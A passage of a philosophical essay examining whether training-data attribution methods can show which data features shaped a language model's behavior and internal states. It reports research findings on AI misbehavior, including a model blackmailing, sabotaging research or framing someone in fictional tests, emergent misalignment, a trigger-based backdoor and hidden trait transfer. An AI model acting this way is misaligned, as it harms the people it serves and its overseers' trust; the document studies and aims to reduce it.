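*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) uses researchers' purposes to argue against historical accounts of what internal states represent. It calls the concerns of interpretability research "largely ahistorical" because researchers want to know how a component contributes to the tasks that people now use the model for. On this view, a component gets its function from those uses, even if nobody knows that the component exists. For example, the minerals that made Roman concrete durable in seawater had the function of resisting fractures, though the Romans knew nothing about them. This is a serious alternative to Dretske's theory of function, but it doesn't explain how training gave a component its influence on the output.

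The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever doubt that looking inside a network can reveal what its outputs mean. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), they describe Lucie, who applies for a mortgage and receives a low credit score from a neural network. Someone could tell Lucie how developers built and trained the network without telling her why she got this score. Cappelen and Dever draw on externalism, the view that what a word or thought means depends partly on its connections to the world outside the speaker's head. An externalist could therefore say that the two models with identical weights differ in what their states mean, even though no experiment on their activations could distinguish them.

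*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) goes further than their earlier work. It treats ChatGPT as a full linguistic and cognitive agent, and holds that people make sense of chatbots by attributing a whole set of attitudes and abilities to them at once. On this view, one could explain the answer "Warsaw" by saying that the model believes Warsaw is the capital of Poland, without examining its activations or its training data. Dretske would have required more, since he counted an internal state as a belief only after recruitment.

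## Do influential examples show which feature of the data shaped the behavior?

An influence score measures the effect of a whole training example, but the third claim in a structuring explanation is about one feature of the examples. The claim is that C came to cause M because C indicated F, not because C indicated something else in the same texts. Deleting a cautious text about medicine removes its subject, tone, length and vocabulary together.

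Suppose that every cautious medical text in the training data is also in formal prose, and let f be the probability of a cautious answer to a formally worded medical question. Here are some invented results from training the same model on four versions of the data:

| Change to the cautious medical texts | f |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Delete them | 0.3 |
| Keep the subject but make the prose informal | 0.3 |
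| Keep the formal prose but change the subject to law | 0.8 |

Deleting the texts lowers f by 0.5, so they have a large effect as examples. Making their prose informal lowers f by the same amount, while changing their subject leaves f unchanged, so the formal prose caused the whole effect. If the results of these two edits were swapped, the subject would have caused the whole effect, but deletion would still lower f by 0.5. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of deletion therefore could not show which feature was responsible.

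An influential example is one whose removal would change the behavior. A feature of the examples is influential if altering it, and leaving the rest of each example alone, would change the behavior. Researchers often look for influential features by reading the highest-scoring examples and noticing what they have in common. This can suggest a feature, but the examples usually share several.

### Looking for a known feature

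Researchers can test whether attribution finds a feature by planting one in the training data. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, fine-tuned an image classifier to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the training pictures of sheep. The classifier learned to rely on the square and often mistook sheep for cows in test pictures without it. A standard method for finding the important parts of a test picture highlighted the sheep. It could not have highlighted the square, which was absent from the picture, like the missing cue in the two-cue model.

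Bacha and George then scored the training pictures by gradient similarity and calculated how a slight change to each pixel would affect each score. In the most influential training picture, this highlighted the red square.

The researchers checked the method on other pictures by keeping only the highest-scoring 20% of a training picture's pixels, replacing the rest with an average value, and training for one more step. The loss on the test picture fell by 0.08 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% of the pixels raised it by 0.08. This is evidence about only one additional step, not the whole training run. A red square is also easier to isolate than the tone or subject of a text, which is spread over many words.

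Sindlinger and colleagues carried out a more demanding test on language models, using grammatical patterns and facts as the known features. Their test had three stages:

1. They used automatic filters to remove all the training sentences with a chosen property.
2. They trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since success on these seemed to depend on the removed sentences.
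3. They ranked the full model's training sentences by influence on each of these items, and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

The grammatical items were pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. A model got a pair right if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. With "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", the subtraction largely cancels the influence of training sentences that are merely about boys or injuries.

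| Property | Example of a correct and an incorrect sentence | Highest share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 51% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 51% |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
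| Facts, mixed public-domain and licensed text | "Paris is in France" / "Paris is in Germany" | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 26% |

These figures are for the models with the most training data, 5.6 billion tokens of mixed text and 4.8 billion of Wikipedia. A simple keyword search did even better on reflexives because words like "himself" are easy to search for. All ten of its top sentences had the property.

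The 86% figure warrants some caution because it comes from the limited set of pairs that the filtered model still got wrong. With the larger training sets, filtering reduced accuracy to chance or below for every grammatical pattern except this one. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filters missed some of the relevant sentences.

Facts were harder to isolate. Filtering lowered accuracy by only three or four percentage points, and only 52 facts in the mixed text and 261 in Wikipedia passed the second stage. Filtering also corrected some answers. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing sentences about Warsaw could stop a model from naming Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic, so that it answers Prague instead. They trained only one model on each version of the data, so training randomness may have affected which facts passed.

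The subtraction is important for finding features, because influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to pick out the relevant training sentences for reflexives and for words that need a negative. But when someone asks why a model gave a particular answer, there is usually no matching wrong answer that differs in only one respect. Choosing a wrong answer to compare it with means deciding which feature to test.

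### Evidence that lacks the pattern

A low share of sentences with the chosen property in the top ten doesn't necessarily mean that influence functions failed, because sentences without it may also have taught the model something relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the other high-scoring sentences for the grammatical patterns contained part of the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could support "The boy hurt himself" because "his" also has to match "boy".

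For the facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both. A model can get some facts right by learning which answers are common, so sentences with one name may have helped.

But some of these results probably came from the scoring method. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the method ignoring gradient lengths, which gives extra weight to a single name in a very short text. Someone who read only the top sentences might conclude that the model learns geography from datelines.

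In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used retraining to test whether sentences without a pattern help a model learn it. They trained five small language models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they ranked the training sentences by influence and set aside as direct evidence any sentence their filters recognized as containing the pattern. They called the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences among the rest indirect evidence.

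Removing the indirect evidence and retraining from the same starting weights lowered accuracy for every pattern in all five models. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency were removed. The effects were also specific to the pattern. Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another pattern's evidence.

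One pattern requires a reflexive, such as "themselves", to match the subject of the sentence even when another noun comes in between. In a test sentence about patients "who can sell some couch", the model has to choose "themselves", which matches "patients", rather than "itself", which matches "couch". The indirect evidence included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a subject and a reflexive but no clause inside the subject that separates them.

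Dai and colleagues compared two possible features of the indirect evidence, shared words and shared structure. The indirect evidence overlapped with the words in the test sentences only 1.15 to 1.33 times as much as the random sentences did. But in the 11 patterns where they could make the comparison, it met the structural conditions in the filters at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. Removing sentences chosen for their word overlap also did less damage.

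This makes structure the better candidate but doesn't isolate it. Retraining removed whole sentences, which may have differed from the random ones in other ways. The filters also partly determined which evidence counted as direct or indirect. One filter recognized only nouns on a fixed list, so "those products" counted as indirect evidence that "those" takes a plural noun because "products" was not on the list. The largest drops in accuracy were generally on patterns that the models had hardly learned, including one on which their original accuracy was only 31%.

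On five patterns, removing the indirect evidence did more damage than removing 60,000 random pieces of direct evidence. Dai and colleagues chose the indirect sentences for their high influence and the direct ones at random, and left the rest of the direct evidence in the training data, so the result doesn't show that models learn mainly from indirect evidence.

### Facts and procedures

A larger search shows most clearly the difference between stating a fact and helping a model to give it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar and used it to rank all 365 million passages in the pretraining data of a model with 8 billion weights. A keyword search put a passage that stated the fact in its top ten for 85% of facts, compared with 52% for TrackStar. But an extra training step on a passage chosen by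 TrackStar raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for one chosen by the keyword search.

Some of the passages TrackStar retrieved supported the answer without stating it. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the correct answer was Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about another man named Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest the model may fall back on associations between names and nationalities.

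However, one more training step measures what the finished model can still learn from a passage. The result is good evidence that passages can help without stating the fact, but weak evidence that passages stating the fact did not matter earlier in training.

Comparing a document's influence on many related questions is a better way to narrow down the feature. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ranking 5 million pretraining documents by influence for two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 highest-ranked documents for 55% of factual questions and 7% of questions that required mathematical reasoning. For the larger model, these figures were 30% and zero.

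Ruis and colleagues found that documents that influenced a model's answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence its answers to other slope questions, even though the numbers were different. The numbers are therefore unlikely to be what mattered. They also tried questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no such correlation, which suggests that the wording wasn't what mattered either. Many of the most influential documents for slope questions gave the method as a formula or in computer code. The researchers concluded that the models had learned procedures from these documents.

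This correlation is stronger evidence than a list of documents for a single question, because changing the question keeps some features and removes others. But some of the correlation seemed to come from how the documents laid out their steps. Code was overrepresented both among the documents that most increased the probability of the models' answers and among those that most reduced it. To show that the procedure mattered, one would need to change it in the documents and repeat the pretraining.

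### Toxic words in ordinary documents

Sometimes the relevant feature takes up only a small part of a document. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 160 million weights on a billion tokens of web text and ranked the documents by their average influence on toxic completions. Deleting the top 10% and retraining reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting the top 50% reduced it by 33%, but also made the model 21% worse on perplexity (a measure of how well it predicts ordinary text) and 13% worse at predicting the last word of a passage.

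Removing documents that a toxicity classifier flagged worked better, lowering the average toxicity of the worst completion for each prompt by 39% with little effect on ordinary text. The comparison favors the classifier because it also scored the completions, but the result is still poor for a ranking that used information about the model itself.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, separate three things that the document scores had mixed together. Coalson and colleagues had a remedy for each:

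- **Common words.** Words like "the" help a model predict toxic and harmless text alike. Subtracting a document's influence on harmless completions reduces their contribution.
- **Isolated high scores.** A harmless document may contain one word with an extreme score. Scoring each token separately, and favoring documents with many high-scoring tokens, makes such words less important.
- **Toxic context.** A toxic expression may extend beyond the highest-scoring word, so the method also selects the tokens on either side.

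With these changes, Coalson and colleagues selected only 2% of the tokens and trained new models to give them a lower probability, rather than deleting them. The average toxicity of the worst completions fell to between a quarter and a fifth of its previous level, or slightly lower, in models with up to about a billion weights.

The improvement came from both better selection and a different intervention. Training a model to avoid an insult would make it less toxic even if that insult had no effect on it in the original run. To learn what the selected tokens did in the original run, one could train a model with those tokens still in the text but without training it to predict them, then do the same with random tokens and compare the results.

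### Why rewriting is closer to the question

Rewriting an example can test a feature more directly than deleting the example, because rewriting can change one property and leave the others alone. The counterfactual about the rat likewise changes only whether food depends on the light.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of change on the same examples. They fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, on instructions and responses. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no known answer or that assume something false. For each model, they selected the examples with the most positive and the most negative estimated influence on abstention, and usually changed 2.5% of the training data at a time.

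Luo and colleagues retrained the models after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight in training, or rewriting their responses. They rewrote the responses to either decline to answer or encourage answering, and left the instructions unchanged. The researchers also made each change to random examples, and kept the order of the data fixed.

Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had small and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the influence estimates. Rewriting them changed abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

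Results were similar for refusals of harmful requests in the largest model, but the advantage of selected examples over random ones varied between tests. On one test, where a higher score is safer, the original model scored 0.841. Deleting the examples that supposedly did most to encourage refusal lowered the score to 0.825, while rewriting them to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.416. Rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.631. On another test, the original model scored 0.792, and rewriting lowered this to 0.334 for the selected examples and 0.346 for random ones. Much of the effect therefore came from the new responses, regardless of which examples were rewritten.

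For abstention, the selected examples do suggest a feature, since those at both ends of the ranking were more likely than usual to involve unanswerable questions. One example ranked as helpful asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declined. One ranked as harmful asked whether two musical works were similar "or not something you know", and the response compared them anyway. The ranking seems to have found the right kind of question, with responses that encouraged abstention at one end and discouraged it at the other.

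But this experiment shows only what the selected examples could teach, because the original models never saw the new responses. A structuring explanation has to identify what the examples actually taught. Testing this would require a narrower edit to the original data, such as spreading the caution evenly over all subjects. The rewritten texts would still have to match the originals in tone and length, or differences in those features could also affect the result.

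### Comparing kinds of training data

Developers can also test features without ranking examples, by training models on different kinds of data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They evaluated the model in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did something of this kind in 22% of cases.

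Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced a similar temptation and behaved well. The rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with additional instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. The best version of this data lowered the rate to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, so the good behavior cannot explain the difference in results. Results were similar when the datasets were the same size.

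Another dataset contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations was as effective as training on about 85 million tokens of the transcripts that resembled the test. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. The rate was 19% without that step and about 1% with the full procedure.

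These comparisons are between models that Kutasov and colleagues trained, so they don't depend on influence estimates. They are good evidence that something in the responses besides the recommended action mattered. Kutasov and colleagues think it was the ethical reasoning, but rewriting could also have changed the tone, length or level of detail. Separating these would require narrower edits.

The experiments are less informative about where the original bad behavior came from. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude's safety training covered too few situations in which the model uses software tools, so it fell back on expectations from pretraining, probably including some from science fiction about badly behaved AI. As evidence, they found that training on new stories about well-behaved AI reduced the problem. But the new stories could have helped even if earlier stories hadn't caused the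 behavior. To test whether they did, Anthropic would have to change the earlier stories and repeat the pretraining.

### A feature that no reader can see

All these tests require someone to think of a feature before changing it. It may be impossible to identify the feature by reading the data, as Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 with an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which researchers prompt one language model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They filter out everything except correctly formatted numbers and fine-tune a second model on the lists. The second model may become more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal.

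At some points in the lists, the cat-loving model chooses a digit that the second model would not have predicted. These digits are the relevant feature, though they are not about cats in any ordinary sense. Nief and colleagues report an earlier finding by Schrodi and colleagues that the effect disappears if fine-tuning skips them. A reader can't spot these digits from the lists alone, so finding them requires comparing the lists with a model's predictions.

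Whether the feature has any influence also depends on how the second model is trained. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits its complexity. In one experiment with a preference for wolves, the model mentioned wolves in 9% of its responses before fine-tuning, 50% after fine-tuning with a rank of 32, and 22% with a rank of 256. When they trained all the weights instead, the animal preferences did not transfer.

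The preference also weakened or disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those used in fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues conclude that the whole effect is an artifact of LoRA. This conclusion fits the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them.

An influence function might correctly give some of these lists a high score, but someone who read the lists would have no idea why and might settle on an irrelevant pattern in the numbers. The same lists could also change one model and leave another unaffected, so an influential feature may exist only in relation to a particular model and way of training it.

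### Five questions about training data

Matlin and colleagues set out what evidence different claims about training data require. They call the result a ladder, although the questions need not be answered in order:

| Question | Relevant evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution estimates for a stated behavior and counterfactual | Whether the same data would be useful in later training |
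| What might explain the contribution? | The content, wording and structure of the data, with rival explanations | Whether the behavior really depended on the pattern that people noticed |
| Does the relationship predict new outcomes? | Predictions tested on separate evidence | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
| Does changing the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and checks for side effects | Whether it helped for the expected reason, and would help elsewhere |
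| How does the data shape the computation? | A separately tested account that connects data, internal states and behavior | Which data to use next |

The ladder is for developers choosing what to train on next, so it has no separate rung for the claim that a particular feature shaped a model in the past. Reading influential examples can suggest which feature mattered, and a successful change to later training data can show that the feature can produce the behavior. Testing the historical claim requires changing that feature in the original data and repeating the original training. Even this would connect the feature only to the model's output, M, and would leave the question about computation open.

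## Can training data be traced to the internal state that produces the behavior?

Dretske's explanation goes from an animal's history to an internal state, C, and from C to the output, M. Ordinary attribution goes straight from training data to M. But the f in an influence function can be any number that changes smoothly with the network's weights, so it can measure C instead of M. Two methods from 2026 measure internal states this way. Mechanistic Data Attribution measures a component of the network, and Concept Influence measures a direction in its activations.

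### Texts that build copying heads

The attention layers of a language model contain many heads, each of which moves information between tokens in its own way. An induction head helps the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the head attends to the token that followed the first "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines these heads as ones that make the right token more likely even when the repeated sequence is random, so meaning can't help. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, which record at each token which token came before it.

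*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) uses an influence function to estimate how each training text affects such a head. Its f measures how strongly the head pushes the model toward the correct token in repeated random sequences. The gradients and the curvature matrix cover only the head's own weights, which makes the calculation much smaller.

They tested the estimates by retraining four models from the open Pythia family, with 14 to 160 million weights, keeping the original data order and random seeds. For each model, they ranked all the texts from the part of training when the head formed, about a million for the smallest model. They then either ignored the gradients of the highest-ranked texts, up to a tenth of the total, or inserted extra copies of them.

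To follow the head's development, the researchers measured how much attention it gave to the right earlier token. This score normally climbs from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. Ignoring the highest-ranked texts during training delayed or weakened the climb, and adding extra copies of them sped it up. Ignoring or copying random texts made almost no difference. The results for previous-token heads were similar.

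The highest-ranked texts were full of repetition. They included XML files with long strings of encoded data, mathematical documents in LaTeX, computer code, database rows, and a text that repeated the letters "Aczg". To check whether any repetitive text would help as much, Chen and colleagues inserted other texts with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, but these helped less.

They also had a language model describe the patterns in the top 2,000 texts and write programs to generate new texts with the same patterns. Adding the generated texts raised the head's score by 10% to 16% in the four models. This is good evidence that the structure of the texts can cause the head to form, since the new texts kept the structure but replaced the content.

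However, the highest-ranked texts mainly affected when the head formed, since the scores eventually reached similar levels with or without them. The head's score still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the texts during the critical period. The structuring cause of an induction head therefore seems to be the repetitiveness of the training data as a whole, and no small group of texts was indispensable.

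The estimates also omit part of the training history, because they cover only a text's direct effect on the head's own weights. If a text helped form a previous-token head, the estimates don't count that contribution to the induction head that later depended on it. A single head may also be too small a unit to count as C, because in the largest model some heads weakened after an intervention while others strengthened and seemed to take over their function.

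### From copying to in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use what came earlier in its input, for instance by learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Chen and colleagues measured it by how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a text than the first 50. Ignoring the highest-ranked texts weakened both the induction heads and in-context learning, and adding extra copies of those texts strengthened both. Chen and colleagues present this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning in general.

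The experiment changed the data, but the data could have affected in-context learning through something other than the heads, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The measure is also a problem because a model that copies well will predict late tokens well even if it can do nothing else with its context.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) separated copying from other kinds of in-context learning in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a model with a billion weights on ordinary text but ignored the loss on any token the model could have predicted by copying (31.7% of all tokens). After 5,000 steps, this model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. Ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens left accuracy at 93.5%.

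The model that had learned so little copying could still learn from examples in its prompt. Şahin and colleagues gave it 34 tasks whose answers it had to produce for itself, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. By the end of training, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question being asked, it scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. Yet it seemed to get worse during training on a measure almost identical to the one Chen and colleagues used. Chen and colleagues' result is therefore convincing for copying but weak evidence about in-context learning as a whole.

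The same experiment comes close to the counterfactual about the rat. The texts still contained all their repetitions, but the model no longer received feedback when copying would have been right, and it developed fewer and weaker induction heads. This supports the claim that the heads came to copy because earlier sequences predicted later ones. The match with the rat case is imperfect, because the model still received feedback when copying would have been wrong.

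Strengthening an internal state (C) doesn't guarantee that the behavior (M) will depend on it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added random sequences followed by exact copies to the training data of models with up to a billion weights. Induction heads became more active, but the models did not consistently learn better from examples in the prompt. Disabling the strongest induction heads did the most damage to models trained only on natural text.

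### A direction as the target

Mechanistic Data Attribution works best for a component that researchers already understand, as Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) point out in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*. For most behaviors, nobody knows of one. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use a direction in the activations instead. If a is the list of activations at one layer and v is a list of the same length, v · a measures how far the activations point in the direction v. Earlier researchers had found directions that seemed to correspond to character traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. With v · a as the behavior measure, the influence function becomes

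estimated effect of z on the concept = −∇(v · a) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where a comes from running the model on a chosen test response.

An ordinary influence function uses the probability of the test response itself, so it also picks up the response's incidental content. In one response, a model encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The ordinary method gave high scores to groups of training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence gave high scores to groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

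Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula in four steps:

1. They leave out H⁻¹, as gradient similarity does.
2. They assume that a training example pushes the activations for the test response in the same way as it pushes its own. The score is then −v · (gradient of the loss on z with respect to its activations).
3. They estimate this push by comparing the training response with the response that the model would have given to the same prompt. This gives the projection difference, v · (a for the training response − a for the model's own response).
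4. They leave out the model's own response, which gives the vector filter, v · a for the training response.

The last step loses information about what the model would learn. Suppose one training response has a value of 5 along v where the model's own response has 4, and another has 3 where the model's own has 0. The vector filter ranks the first response higher, but the projection differences are 1 and 3, so the model would have to change more to match the second.

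The simpler scores are much faster to compute. For 1,000 examples, an ordinary influence function took 1,161 seconds and Concept Influence took 1,170, while the projection difference took 142 and the vector filter took 57. The vector filter was about 20 times as fast as the two influence methods, even before counting the time they needed to estimate the curvature. It can also run before fine-tuning begins. But neither of the simpler scores estimates how the model would have differed without a given example.

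### Removing the examples that spread misbehavior

Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad response makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and four datasets in which half the responses were harmless and half were bad. The bad responses were extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to school math problems. One bad response suggested that a person with diabetes might skip every third dose of insulin.

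Another language model judged how evil or sycophantic each fine-tuned model's answers were. The researchers ranked the training examples with each of the four methods, removed the top-ranked ones and fine-tuned again. This substantially reduced the bad behavior, while training only on the top-ranked examples increased it. Sometimes training on just the top 10% to 20% of the examples produced a more evil model than training on the full dataset.

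| Model and trait | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen, evil | Concept Influence did best on all four datasets |
| Qwen, sycophancy | Projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice |
| Llama, both traits | Ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that used a direction |

Training on insecure code didn't make Llama misbehave. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics problems, perhaps because a mathematical error doesn't resemble evil behavior. But it did best on a real dataset of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

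This is strong evidence that a direction can help find harmful training data, but weaker evidence that the direction is the C that produces the behavior, because removing the examples found with it would work just as well if it only detected harmful content. Researchers have to change the state inside the model, as in activation patching, to find out whether it produces the behavior.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced harmful training data to internal features that produce misaligned behavior. They fine-tuned four open models on harmful or sound advice and looked for features that were more active after the harmful version. They then added these features, one at a time, to the activations of models trained only on the sound advice. The feature with the strongest effect made 62% of a model's answers misaligned,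 whereas harmful fine-tuning had never produced more than 35%. Adding random features had almost no effect.

Next they searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features. Many described fictional villains, or people dominating and abusing others. Fine-tuning on the top documents made 21 of the 23 features more active, but the human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned and often made their answers incoherent. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material produced misaligned answers up to about 10% of the time.

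So data can strengthen C, and C can produce M, without the data producing M. The web documents may have strengthened the features too little, or not in the situations where the models answer questions. We can't establish a path from data to behavior by testing its two halves in separate experiments.

### Recruitment or joint formation?

Dretske supposed that C already indicates something when learning connects it to M. Training can also build C and its connection together, or connect C to new inputs. A model with two weights shows the difference:

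C = ax and output = bC

Suppose we train it in small steps to give an output of 1 when x is 1. Each step changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a. The result depends on where the weights start:

| What happens | a and b before training | Output before training if we set C to 1 | a and b after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and connection form together | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 and 1 |
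| Training recruits an existing state | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1.27 and 0.79 |
| An existing state gains a new input | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.79 and 1.27 |

All three finished models give the same output. To tell them apart, we can check a copy saved before training to see whether C responds to the input and whether changing C changes the output. If training recruited C, then C should respond to the input before it has any control over the output. Even then, training changes the state as well as its connection, since a rises from 1 to 1.27.

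*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of recruitment in a language model. Models trained to reason step by step often backtrack, which means they stop, write "Wait" and try another approach. Ward and colleagues ran the original Llama-3.1-8B on texts in which a reasoning model had backtracked, and found a direction in Llama's activations shortly before each change of approach. Adding this direction to the reasoning model, a fine-tuned version of Llama, made it backtrack more often, but adding it to the original model did not make it backtrack. The original model already had this internal state, and fine-tuning gave the state control over backtracking.

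Emergent misalignment looks more like the case in the last row of the table. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a "toxic persona" feature that could push the model toward misbehavior before any harmful fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the role of the assistant. If so, the connection from C to M predates fine-tuning, which changes the conditions under which C occurs. Similarly, a rat that already pressed the bar whenever it saw a light might begin to see lights in the dark.

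Fine-tuning can also strengthen a mechanism that already works, as conditioning did in the sea slug. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined how models track which object is where. One fine-tuned version of Llama-7B used roughly the same circuit as the original, while two others needed additional components to reach full performance.

Fine-tuning seems to create some internal states. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to write malicious text when the prompt contained a trigger and ordinary stories otherwise. They compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning and found some that seemed to be new. Each training example's influence on these features distinguished the malicious examples from the ordinary ones very accurately. The method Vetter and colleagues used detects only changes in features that already exist, so their results can't show that fine-tuning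 never builds new ones.

In pretraining, we would expect an indicator and the mechanism that uses it to form together, but induction heads are a mixed case. They use the record of the preceding token that previous-token heads provide. In the smallest Pythia model, Chen and colleagues placed the previous-token head's formation within the first 1,200 steps and the induction head's between steps 1,000 and 2,000, which looks like recruitment of an existing indicator. In the three larger models, the two periods overlapped almost completely, so determining which head formed first would require testing many saved copies from those periods.

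Habibi and colleagues measure the two changes separately. They take one gradient step on a training example, then measure how it changed a set of features and how it changed the probability that the model would refuse a request. This can show whether an example acts mainly on the features or on the output, but the change in refusal could come from parts of the model outside those features. Their simple formula for predicting refusal from the features was also only slightly more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome (69.6% versus 68.0% on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests).

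### What the state indicated

Even when a state has clearly been recruited, researchers may not know F, the condition it indicates. Ward and colleagues found that their direction was active in many contexts, sometimes without backtracking, and that backtracking sometimes occurred without it. The direction might indicate doubt, difficulty or the end of a line of thought. Until researchers know which, they can't test whether fine-tuning gave it control over backtracking because of what it indicated.

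The persona features have more informative names, but a name can be misleading. The pretraining documents that most activated the toxic persona feature contained quotations from morally questionable characters. The feature could therefore indicate that such a character is speaking, that the language is abusive, or that the text is a certain kind of fiction. Vetter and colleagues found that some of their features responded to irony or mockery on almost any subject. Because the models' pretraining data was undisclosed, they had to use a substitute and could not measure what the features had indicated during the original training.

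Induction heads are the best case because their possible F is easy to state: the token that followed last time is about to follow again. A researcher could go through the original training texts and count how often F was true when the head was active. Chen and colleagues instead tested the heads on repeated random sequences, where F is always true. Their test shows what the heads can do, but in ordinary text a repeated word is often followed by something different, and how reliably the head indicates F depends on how often this happens.

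## Which parts of Dretske's account can these methods test?

Dretske described learning only in outline and didn't say what C and M were in any real nervous system. In 1989, Lockery and Stich compared his outline with what biologists knew about conditioning in the sea slug *Aplysia*. This is a useful precedent because it separates what examining the circuit can reveal about a structuring explanation from what depends on the animal's history.

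### The precedent of the sea slug

Dretske's account requires internal states that indicate outside conditions, and *Aplysia* has them, since each sensory neuron in the siphon responds to touch on a particular region. The account also requires something that produces the movement, and motor neurons withdraw the gill. Finally, learning has to favor one indicator over the others, as it did when experimenters paired activity in one of the more than 20 sensory neurons with tail shocks. Another neuron, which responds to the shocks, strengthens the paired neuron's connection to the motor neurons.

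The experiment closely matches Dretske's account but leaves out part of it. The experimenters paired the shock with activity in the sensory neuron. If an electrode had caused that activity, with nothing touching the siphon, the connection would presumably have grown just as strong. The experiment therefore shows that C gained control because it was active at the right times, but it doesn't show that what C indicated mattered.

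Lockery and Stich add that even a complete account of the circuitry would not explain why one rat presses the lever when the light comes on and its identical twin does not. Examining the rats' brains might reveal a stronger connection in one, but to explain that difference we need to know what happened to each rat. Neural networks are better suited to this comparison than rats because researchers can copy a half-trained network exactly and train the two copies on different data.

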